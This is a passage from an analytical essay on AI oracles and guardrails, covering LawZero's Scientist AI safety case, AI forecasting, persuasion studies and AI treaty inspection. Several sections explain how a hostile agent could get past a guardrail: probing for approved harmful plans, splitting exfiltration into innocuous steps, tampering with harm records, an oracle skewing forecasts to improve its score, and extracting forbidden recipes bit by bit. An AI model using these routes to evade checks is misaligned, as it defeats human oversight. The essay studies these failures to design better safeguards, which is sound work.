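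Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent died many times when the threshold was 10%. If every lever it pulled had exactly a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent would have about a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds.

The researchers also checked the harm estimates. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Overall, it still overestimated harm more often than the theorem guaranteed, because it overestimated the danger of the safer levers. A guardrail can therefore seem conservative across all actions but underestimate the harm from the most dangerous ones.

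A 95% guarantee in this game would require α to be below about 0.00005, at the cautious end of the range, where the agent earned little. The game was also an easy test because the list of theories always included the true one and was short enough to search completely, and a guardrail for real plans would have neither advantage.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more general system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to help scientists make discoveries, act as a guardrail for AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. The third use raises the problems of alignment research described earlier, since people would have to judge long and unfamiliar answers, whereas a guardrail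 only needs to return a number.

They think such a predictor would have no incentive to influence events, because developers would train it on a fixed dataset and changing events could not improve its score. Only the correct probabilities would get the best score, so more computing power should make the predictor both more accurate and safer. In contrast, they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

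A model could also acquire goals by imitation, since learning to continue human text may teach it to flatter, deceive or protect itself as people do. LawZero's remedy is to label the training data so that the predictor can tell facts from claims. For example, the statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would be recorded as a claim published on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. To explain why somebody made a claim, the predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. Bengio summarised the approach in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, by saying that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

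The 2025 paper also suggests having the system predict a world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. One critic objected that these predictions would be less accurate in the real world, because people want predictions to act on them. Counterfactual oracles have the same drawback. LawZero's 2026 design avoids it by letting the predictor forecast the effects of its own answers. The objection is also weaker for a guardrail, which only needs to predict what would happen if an action went ahead.

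### The 2026 safety case

In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues ask whether training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their system checks its own answers before releasing them. It estimates the probability of harm if it releases the answer, p₁, and if it stays silent, p₀. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm would rise by at least a threshold t:

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ t

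In the toxin example from LawZero, the predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working. But it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

This formula is stricter about new dangers than existing ones. An increase in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, while an increase from 50% to 60% counts as only 0.41. In a crisis where harm was already likely, the guardrail might therefore release an answer that made harm ten percentage points more likely.

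In the safety case, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment. Because the predictor supplies the guardrail's estimates, dangerous answers would pass the check only if the predictor repeatedly underestimated harm.

The main theorem groups predictors by how closely they match the ideal one. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the predictors are still random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

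P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once we assume a limit on C. The argument therefore depends on C and R being small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If the necessary errors were independent and 1% of predictors made each one, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

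This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the number could be vastly larger. A single false belief, such as the belief that a certain kind of reassurance is always harmless, might cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100,000 had that belief, R would be at least 10⁻⁵. According to the safety case itself, dangerous predictors may not be so rare if harmful errors match the ways predictors commonly differ.

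They expect C to be small because training does not reward predictors for the consequences of their answers. Training therefore does not directly favour dangerous predictors, although it could still do so by accident.

The argument has several other requirements:

- Developers must not choose between versions of the predictor by looking at what happened after people used them.
- Nobody may have designed the training data or the priors to steer people towards harm.
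- The range of theories must include a correct one, and the same causal laws must apply in the future as in the past.
- Even an ideally honest predictor must be safe behind the guardrail over the whole deployment.

The safety case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions designed to fool the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on top of one. These exclusions matter when the predictor is used as a guardrail, because a hostile agent might well design its proposals to fool it. The theorem limits the chance that the predictor has dangerous aims of its own, but it does not limit this risk.

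The predictor might know about a danger but not report it. Bengio and colleagues reply that it has to explain its estimates through statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability, and that training penalises inconsistent explanations. They concede that it may still hold beliefs it can't put into words. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. For a guardrail, failing to mention a danger can be as bad as lying about it, so the rule should allow an action only if the predictor is confident that the action is harmless.

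### LawZero's evidence so far

The safety case reports no experiments but suggests one that could disprove part of its argument. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, then look for dangerous ones among those that fit the training target about equally well. If they found many, R could not be small. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because this search might miss dangerous predictors that are rare or well hidden. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety case and described the system as ideal for monitoring frontier AI.

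LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disrupted a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by switching off part of the activity or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disrupted. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Because some developers switch off parts of a model's activity during training, a model might be able to use these disruptions to recognise training and behave differently. The experiment partly supports LawZero's worries about current models, but it doesn't test the proposed guardrail.

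In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. The slot machine game therefore seems to be the most direct evidence so far of how this kind of guardrail performs, and its results were mixed.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the system's designers, who can write it in ordinary language. If the wording is ambiguous, the predictor should account for several interpretations, including those under which the action is harmful. They concede that a definition that could withstand an AI trying to get around it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that the definition doesn't need to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system.

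This reply works for the predictor but not for an agent that the guardrail is checking. The agent looks for the most rewarding action the guardrail will approve, so it will tend to find harms the definition leaves out. If the definition covers deaths and financial losses but not privacy, a profit-seeking agent may sell medical records.

Narrower definitions of harm are easier to apply. One example in the safety case is an action that meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down an AI. This would include copying the AI's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) to an outside server, or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. People with very different politics could agree to block such actions, which are also directly relevant to AI risk.

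Another example of harm is an action that gives one person or organisation too much economic or political power. The guardrail's owner has an obvious reason to exempt itself from this check. A government could also define peaceful protest as harm, and an honest predictor would then help it prevent protests.

Even with a good definition of harm, the oracle has to learn about harm from records. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when somebody records it. The two predict the same thing as long as the records are accurate. But if an agent disables a camera and then causes an accident, nobody records any harm, and the data begin to favour the wrong theory. They propose making α small enough to keep both theories and treating tampering as a harm in itself. The guardrail has to block the first attempt at tampering, because if it succeeded,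 the evidence would count against the correct theory.

### Does the checker need to match the planner?

A guardrail can catch some harmful plans without being as smart as the agent it monitors, although The Digital Speaker, a technology commentary site, writes that it must be as smart. A building inspector can reject a staircase with no handrail without being able to design the building, and a fairly simple program could block any attempt to send a model's weights outside the company.

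An oracle's list of theories is more likely to omit a danger that comes from something unfamiliar. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Scientists did not propose until 1974 that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer. An oracle limited to the theories of 1930 would probably have approved them. The cautious rule would not have helped, because it chooses the most worrying theory on the list, and none of them would have included this danger.

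A weaker checker can still be safe if it recognises what it doesn't understand and blocks it. The planner would then have to explain its plan in steps simple enough for the checker to follow, which may rule out the cleverest plans. The weaker the checker is, the more plans it would block, and a very weak one could be safe but nearly useless.

How capable the guardrail must be also depends on who is making the plan. A hostile agent may design its plans to get past the guardrail, while a human engineer's mistakes are accidental. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful plans at random, an agent that can try 100 different ones has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, compared with about 3% if it can try only three. Operators should limit resubmissions and have a person investigate when the guardrail blocks something serious. They should also tell the agent only whether it may proceed,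 because a precise probability would let it see which changes brought a harmful plan closer to approval.

An agent might also learn which kinds of plans the checker rates as less harmful than they are. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to compute the posteriors and search for a cautious theory quickly enough. A neural network would have to approximate both the posteriors and the search, and a small average error would offer little protection if an agent could find the plans where the error is largest.

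### Long plans made of acceptable steps

A guardrail that checks each step separately can approve a plan that is likely to cause harm, even if it assesses every step correctly. Suppose it approves any step with less than a 1% chance of causing harm, and an agent takes 1,000 steps that each have an independent 0.1% chance. The guardrail would approve every step, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%.

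Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment among its steps. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, each step could have a risk of at most 0.001%. But an oracle that considers many unlikely theories will rarely give an estimate that low, so this limit would block nearly every step.

Steps that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. An agent trying to copy itself to another company's computers might compress a large file, open a storage account, raise a transfer limit and schedule a nightly backup, each of which is an ordinary request. LawZero's predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a long scheme of its own. But without that memory, it can detect this pattern only if the surrounding software supplies the history. If four agents each make one of the requests,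 the history has to include the requests from all four agents.

Checking the whole plan at the start would help, but later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones, so the operators could check the outline first and then each step together with everything that came before it. They could also ask a person to approve the stages that would be hardest to undo. If they can specify exactly what must never happen inside a computer, a proof that the software meets that specification would be better than these checks, because it covers every possible sequence of steps.

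### What over-caution costs

A guardrail that blocks too many harmless actions may end up preventing no harm. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 99 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones. About 98% of the blocked actions would be harmless, so the people reviewing them would soon be tempted to approve everything.

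False alarms would disrupt long tasks most. An agent that needed 200 harmless steps would have less than one chance in 10,000 of finishing without one. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that having a human mentor demonstrate safe behaviour might limit unnecessary blocking, but they leave open how much it would help.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. An operator may have to cut power to one district to save the rest of an electricity grid, and a guardrail that checked only for danger to that district would block the cut and let the whole grid fail. The 2026 safety case assumes that withholding an answer is the safer choice, and requires a separate analysis for other situations. People would need to specify a safe fallback for those situations in advance, but in an emergency there may not be one.

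A guardrail simpler than Scientist AI could be ready sooner if it covered only a few serious actions, such as copying a model's weights, turning off monitoring or giving an agent internet access. These decisions are rare enough that a false alarm might require only a short meeting, and people can usually understand why the actions are dangerous.

It would be much harder to rely on an oracle's estimate of the probability that releasing a powerful new model will cause a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that a type of action causes harm less than once in 10,000 tries, people would need about 30,000 independent trials without harm. They can run that many trials of a file transfer on a test network, but not of releasing a new kind of AI.

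## Forecasts, policy advice and treaty inspection

Governments must decide whether to license large training runs or sign a treaty that limits them, and neither a proof nor repeated trials can settle such questions. An oracle could forecast events, advise on policy, or inspect a rival's computers. Each of these uses requires more trust than the last. Anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, and officials can check many of the claims in a policy memo. But if an oracle examines a country's secret data and reports only that the country has complied, the other side cannot check the report against the data.

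### How well AI forecasts

Forecasters usually measure accuracy on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability:

b = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Like the squared-error reward for counterfactual oracles, the score favours honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming the event is certain.

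The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the average Brier score, b, into a "Brier Index", (1 − √b) × 100%. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100%, and one who always answers 50% scores 50%. When they wrote, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%.

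A reader pointed out that the index does not reward honesty on a single question, although Kučinskas and colleagues say it does. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect an index of 58% by saying so and 70% by claiming to be certain it will happen. Developers who train an oracle on one question at a time should therefore base the reward on the Brier score itself.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

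The Forecasting Research Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, with the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots. On a question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

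100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, roughly the score for giving the right answer a 57% chance when the professionals gave it 70%. By summer 2026 the average was −0.26, equivalent to 69.8% against 70% (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That difference between the bots and the professionals was far too small to be statistically significant, although the four best individual forecasters were all human. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a government would need to choose a forecaster by its track record.

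### Which policy questions can be scored

Many questions about AI policy resolve quickly enough to build such a record. In its spring tournament, Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was) and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. A government could similarly ask whether a legislature will pass a particular bill this session, whether a company will publish a safety report before releasing its next model, or whether a regulator will open an investigation by June. It could score a hundred such forecasts in a year.

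Nobody can score a forecast about whether a licensing law will prevent a catastrophe by 2040 until it is too late to use the result. Accuracy on short-term questions is only weak evidence of accuracy on long-term ones. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, most of the ForecastBench questions that have resolved so far had short horizons.

AI forecasters also seem to be worst at predicting AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open mathematical problems, before the end of the year. Alexander counts this forecast among their failures. Underestimating progress every year is stronger evidence of bias than a single miss would be. Governments that relied on an oracle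 with this bias would think they had more time than they do.

### The forecast that nobody can check

Governments mostly want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Suppose a government is considering requiring companies to have a licence to train very large models. It asks an oracle for the chance of a serious AI incident within two years, with and without the requirement. It defines a serious incident as one that kills somebody or costs more than $100 million, so that people can later agree on whether one occurred. The oracle answers 40% with the requirement and 90% without it, and the government adopts it.

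Two years later, officials can score the 40% forecast but not the 90% forecast, because they never see what would have happened without the rule. Yet the case for the rule depended on the difference between the two. If the oracle had said 60% or 99% instead of 90%, the government would have made the same decision and the oracle would have received the same score.

An oracle that cares only about its score could exploit this. Suppose it believes that 40% and 90% are correct. If it reports both honestly, the government adopts the rule and the oracle's average penalty is 0.24. If it instead claims that the rule would raise the risk to 95%, the government rejects the rule, so officials can't test that claim. They score only the honest forecast of 90%, and the average penalty falls to 0.09. The oracle earns a better score by steering the country towards the more dangerous policy because, as in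 the earlier example of the bank, the outcome is more predictable.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that this can happen whenever people ask self-interested experts about several actions and then take the one with the best forecast. The usual solution is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen. If the government takes the less promising option 1% of the time, it multiplies the oracle's score for that option by 100 when it does so. On average, both forecasts then count equally, whichever way the oracle tries to push the decision.

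The drawback is that the government must sometimes adopt a policy it expects to be worse. No parliament is likely to decide on a licensing law this way. But a regulator responsible for fifty companies could inspect some of them, chosen at random, and compare their results with those of the rest. This would test forecasts about whether inspections work.

Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against something that people can observe no matter what they decide. For example, the government could secretly commission a study of how licensing affected safety in another industry and have the oracle predict its findings. This works only if the study is a good guide to the effects of the AI rule.

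Another approach, from *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to make two predictors compete. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the other's. Steering the government towards a predictable outcome no longer helps, because it makes the rival's forecast more accurate too. The paper proves that predictors in such a competition have no incentive to influence which action people take, and tests the method in a toy environment. The method would not help if the two predictors colluded or both preferred the same policy for some other reason.

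Experts often have something to gain from a dishonest forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of an employee who misreports demand for a product so that the company spends its research budget on her division. It develops scoring rules that make honesty worthwhile even for someone with such an interest. This is harder with an oracle, because people may not know what a misaligned one has to gain.

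### When an honest forecast points the wrong way

Even two honest forecasts can mislead a government about whether a rule works. Suppose there is an even chance that the next two years will be dangerous or calm, and that licensing reduces the risk of an incident in both cases:

| | Risk with the rule | Risk without it | Chance that the government adopts the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous period | 40% | 60% | 90% |
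| Calm period | 5% | 10% | 10% |

If we learn only that the government adopted the rule, the period is probably dangerous and the chance of an incident is 36.5%. If we learn only that it did not, the period is probably calm and the chance is 15%. An honest oracle that forecasts what will happen "if the government adopts the rule" would therefore make a useful rule look harmful.

The remedy Alexander describes is to ask for a separate forecast under each set of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but would only increase the cost of using an AI. At least one company already does something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The government still has to think of the right conditions.

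About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The institute is now studying the problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, so they can score forecasts for both choices. Real policy decisions can't be rerun this way, so good results in the game would be encouraging but indirect evidence of how well AI can forecast their effects.

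### Advice that changes minds

A policy adviser explains why the government should adopt a licensing rule and answers objections, so it has many more opportunities to influence its readers than a system that only supplies numbers. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mentioned earlier give the best idea of how large that influence might be.

The nearly 77,000 participants, all adults in the UK, rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with a chatbot. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position.

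Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most effective methods would raise this to 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. On average, someone who rated a policy at 30 would end up at about 56, past the midpoint. Between 36% and 42% of the change produced by conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month.

A weak model can be persuasive too. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This increased the persuasive effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points. Using a weak model as an adviser therefore protects less against persuasion than against, say, hacking. Developers who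 choose between an adviser's replies based on officials' ratings could also unintentionally select for persuasion.

Telling a model to concentrate on information raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Concentrating on information sometimes made models much less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it concentrated on information, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The most persuasive combinations produced about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which nearly 30%, or six or seven, were false. The average conversation contained fewer than six claims, of which about one was false.

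Checking the facts may not protect officials, because the false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An adviser could probably sway officials just as well with true claims that all favoured one side. For example, it could cite five real studies that found licensing harmful and leave out seven that found it useful, and checking the five would not reveal the omission.

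These experiments used paid volunteers, who had little at stake and could not consult anyone, whereas ministers have staff to consult and are used to lobbyists. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. These results fall far short of the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, which could persuade any world leader it talked to. Still, a ten-point shift among the members of a divided committee could easily decide a vote.

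Restricting the form of the advice would help somewhat. A 200-word message had only about two-thirds to 70% of the effect of a conversation, so officials could ask for a short memo and bar the adviser from replying to their objections. They could also limit the number of claims and require a source for each. To reduce the danger of one-sided evidence, they could have separate advisers argue for and against the rule. But the safest use may be to ask for material that officials can judge for themselves, such as a list of loopholes in a draft law. A lawyer can check each loophole against the draft, whereas officials would have to trust the adviser's judgement to act on a recommendation to pass the law.

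### A model that inspects secrets

Rivals may want an answer that depends on information neither will show the other. Cryptographers illustrate this with two millionaires who want to find out who is richer without revealing how much they have. Cryptographic methods can solve this problem, but they require an exact description of the calculation, and nobody can write one for determining whether code secretly trains an AI.

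Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using an AI model as a trusted go-between. It would work as follows:

1. Both sides agree on a model, a prompt, the kind of data the model will receive and the answers it may give.
2. They put the model in a sealed environment and confirm that it is the one they agreed on.
3. Each side supplies its secret data, which the other cannot see.
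4. The model produces an answer, and a separate filter blocks anything that is not on the list of permitted answers.
5. The system erases everything the model has read.

In the millionaires example, the model may answer only "first" or "second". In another of their examples, a regulator suspects that a company stores customers' data insecurely. The company will not show the regulator its code, but it lets the model read the code and answer "YES" or "NO". This is a bounded oracle with a one-bit answer, and the limit protects the company's secrets as well as restricting the model.

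A one-bit answer reveals very little, but someone who could choose the questions freely could extract a 256-bit encryption key by asking 256 of them. Both sides must therefore approve the exact wording of the prompt and the number of times anyone may use it.

### What both sides must verify

Shumailov and colleagues say that such a system needs to keep no memory between uses, strictly control how information flows in and out, and use a trustworthy model that is good at the task. They describe an extreme version in which the model is built into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to clear its memory.

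Existing hardware falls short of this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and prove to outsiders which program it is. But Shumailov and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, the leading AI chips did not keep data in their memory confidential or guarantee that they erased it, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on. Secrets can also leak through the time a calculation takes or the power it uses. Operators could prevent the timing leak by releasing every answer at a fixed time, as Alice did with her theorem prover.

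The model itself is harder to verify. If both sides can examine its weights, they can confirm that neither has swapped it for another. But a side that wants to cheat can then experiment on a private copy until it finds harmless-looking text that makes the model answer "compliant", and insert that text into its own code. Keeping the weights secret makes this more difficult, but then at least one side has to trust a model it cannot examine.

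The two sides could each choose a model and run both on the same data, with human inspectors investigating any disagreements. A country that had rigged its own model would still have to fool its rival's. This does not work if both models are misaligned in the same way, for example if both approve everything so that AI development can continue. The parties could test for this by planting violations in some of the data. If a model caught all of 300 random planted violations, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. Because the model keeps no memory, it could not learn over time how tests differ from real inspections, though it might recognise a poorly disguised test.

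Finally, the model has to be competent. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the simple task of checking whether any two connected points in a three-coloured network had the same colour. The model recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. Current models are far more capable, but a more lasting lesson is that the model was better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly. The parties should use an ordinary program to apply exact rules, and use the model only for questions that require judgement.

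### Inspecting AI training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that could use such an inspector. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which took about four times as many calculations to train.

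The coalition would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The treaty concentrates on large groups of chips because, at that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit, while 10,000 would need about three days.

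At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to these chips to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. The chips may be running military software or a company's most valuable model, and the owner of that software or model will not want a rival's inspectors to read the code.

An AI model could inspect code and computing records for the parties to a treaty. People would count the chips and install tamper-proof meters to record how much work each chip did. An ordinary program would add up the calculations. The model would then read the code and the records and decide whether, for instance, a job labelled as a weather simulation was really training an AI. It could answer only "compliant" or "not compliant", and an answer of "not compliant" would lead to a visit by human inspectors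 both sides had accepted.

The model would need to see all the relevant records together. A country could divide a forbidden run of 2 × 10²⁴ calculations into just over 200 pieces, each small enough to need no approval. A model that checked one piece at a time, with no memory of the others, would pass them all. If the pieces ran in different data centres, the system would have to collect the records from all of them before the model answered.

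The inspector also cannot detect a data centre that has not been disclosed to it. It can correctly report that a country's records comply with the treaty while the forbidden run takes place at a secret site. A treaty would therefore need the model to word its finding as "these records show no violation", and no government should take this to mean that the country is complying.

### Would institutions do the work anyway?

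The draft treaty relies on a lot of human effort. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find hidden chips by following supply chains, monitoring electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. The coalition would use sanctions if necessary to bring in reluctant countries. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that the political will is missing. On this view, an oracle adds little. Yudkowsky and Soares said the same about proofs under a worldwide regime that permits only theorem-proving AI.

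Carlsmith is more hopeful about what AI can add. He suggests it could help people restrain AI development through trustworthy inspections that preserve privacy, monitoring mechanisms on chips and better-designed policies, among other ways. These could build political will indirectly, since governments' willingness to sign a treaty may depend on what they would have to give up and how likely their rivals are to cheat.

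Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3 points compared with a race, and would lose 5 points if it held back while its rival secretly went ahead. Let q be the chance that the rival cheats without getting caught, and c the cost of the secrets that inspections would reveal. Signing is better than racing if

3(1 − q) − 5q − c > 0

If c is 2, the government should sign only if q is below 12.5%. If an inspector model reduces c to zero, the government can accept any q below 37.5%. A government that thought q was 25% would therefore refuse a treaty with ordinary inspections but sign one with the model, even if the model caught no more cheating than people would. Catching more cheating would strengthen the case for signing.

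But the model makes no difference to a government that expects to win the race and would rather run it. Such a government sees restraint as a loss, so it will refuse a treaty even if cheating is impossible and inspections cost nothing. Inspection cannot change its mind, though forecasts or evidence about the danger might. The sceptics are therefore right about cases where leaders do not want a treaty, but better verification could make one possible where leaders want it and don't trust each other.

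An AI treaty inspector is an unusually good counterexample to the claim that a useful oracle must be dangerously capable, because it only has to recognise a training run, not invent anything. It would need to be more capable if a cheating country used AI to disguise its code. Signing a treaty early would limit this problem by stopping both sides from training much stronger models. If governments waited until one of them had an AI far more capable than the inspector, the other would have little reason to trust a finding that its rival was complying.

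## How users and competitors can undo an oracle's limits

Most oracles would have a single owner, who could ask anything and act on the answers freely. Two governments that shared an oracle as a treaty inspector, by contrast, would agree on its questions and watch each other. Even if an oracle were perfectly honest, its owner or a customer could build an agent out of it. A competitor could also skip the oracle and sell an agent that does the same job faster.

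### Turning a predictor into an agent

Suppose an oracle does nothing but predict. Somebody who wants an agent can write a short program that repeats four steps:

1. Describe a goal and everything that has happened so far.
2. Ask the oracle what a skilled agent with that goal would do next.
3. Carry out the answer.
4. Add the result to the description.

If the goal is to take customers from a rival firm, the program might register a website in the first round and buy advertisements in the second. In the twentieth, it might send journalists a false story about the rival, because a skilled and unscrupulous agent would. The oracle has no goal and no memory of earlier questions, but the program supplies both, so the two together behave like an agent.

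In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, the honest predictor described earlier, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn an oracle into an agent, even by accident. Restricting the oracle to probabilities doesn't prevent this. A program can list 1,000 possible actions, ask the oracle how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability.

Wei Dai proposed a deliberate version, called "Superintelligent Agents", as another entry in *Contest*. A counterfactual oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine immediately carries out the recommendation. After an erasure, the real committee meets and decides. The committee can also recommend asking the oracle more questions. For example, the oracle might predict the consequences of several actions, then predict which one the committee would choose after reading those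 forecasts.

This agent should be safer than the unscrupulous one because it does what people would have advised, provided the owner picks a decent committee. But nobody reviews its actions unless there is an erasure. Wei Dai compared the design with the entry in which people receive a predicted message from their future selves. The only difference he saw was that his agent could act faster, because it didn't need a real person to act on the answer.

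The gain in speed could be large. Suppose the oracle answers in a second and the real committee needs an hour. With a 1% erasure rate, the average action takes 37 seconds, about 97 times faster than asking the committee every time. With a 0.01% rate, it takes 1.4 seconds. An owner in a hurry would therefore want fewer erasures, which would mean real people decided less often.

The 2025 paper proposes that a second copy of the predictor check each question and answer for danger. This might stop misuse by a customer who can reach the oracle only through the owner's software, but not by an owner who turns the check off or a thief who has copied the model. Bengio and colleagues accept that these risks require laws and treaties as well as technical measures.

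LawZero now plans to build an agent from its own predictor. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into a separate program that people can inspect, and use the predictor to vet what that program does. Their guarantee covers only the predictor. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that an agent with similar guarantees is the next step after the guardrail, since agents are "what the world is demanding and building". The agent would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. This adds the safety goal to the method with 1,000 probabilities, and a less careful user could leave it out.

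### Extracting a design one bit at a time

A limit on the length of each answer achieves little if people can ask as many questions as they like. The bit-by-bit questions that kept a theorem-proving oracle from choosing between designs would also let a malicious user extract a forbidden recipe. A recipe of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 16,000 questions. Asking them would take less than four and a half hours at one per second, but nearly 44 years at one per day.

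People who already know most of the recipe need far fewer questions. Suppose somebody lacks only the right temperature, which could be any of 1,000 settings. They can ask whether it is above the 500th setting, keep halving the remaining range, and find it in ten questions. So a question limit that stops people from getting a whole design may not stop them from getting the last detail they need.

As with long plans, a guardrail has to evaluate the whole series of answers, because learning the 9,000th bit of a recipe barely changes the chance that somebody will use it.

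Limiting each user's questions also requires the owner to know who the users are. If each account is allowed 100 yes-or-no questions, someone with 1,000 accounts can obtain 100,000 bits, enough for six such recipes. The owner could verify identities, or set one limit for each dangerous subject that all users share.

A strict limit on the whole series would also restrict good uses. Each answer in the "Bug Finder" entry contains about 25 bits, so a total allowance of 1,000 bits would cover 40 suspected bugs in a program that might contain thousands. An owner could reasonably allow many more questions about a customer's own software than about toxins. People could also review a list of questions before anyone asks them, and they would know something was wrong if they saw 16,000 questions about consecutive bits of an unnamed recipe.

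### Power for the first owner

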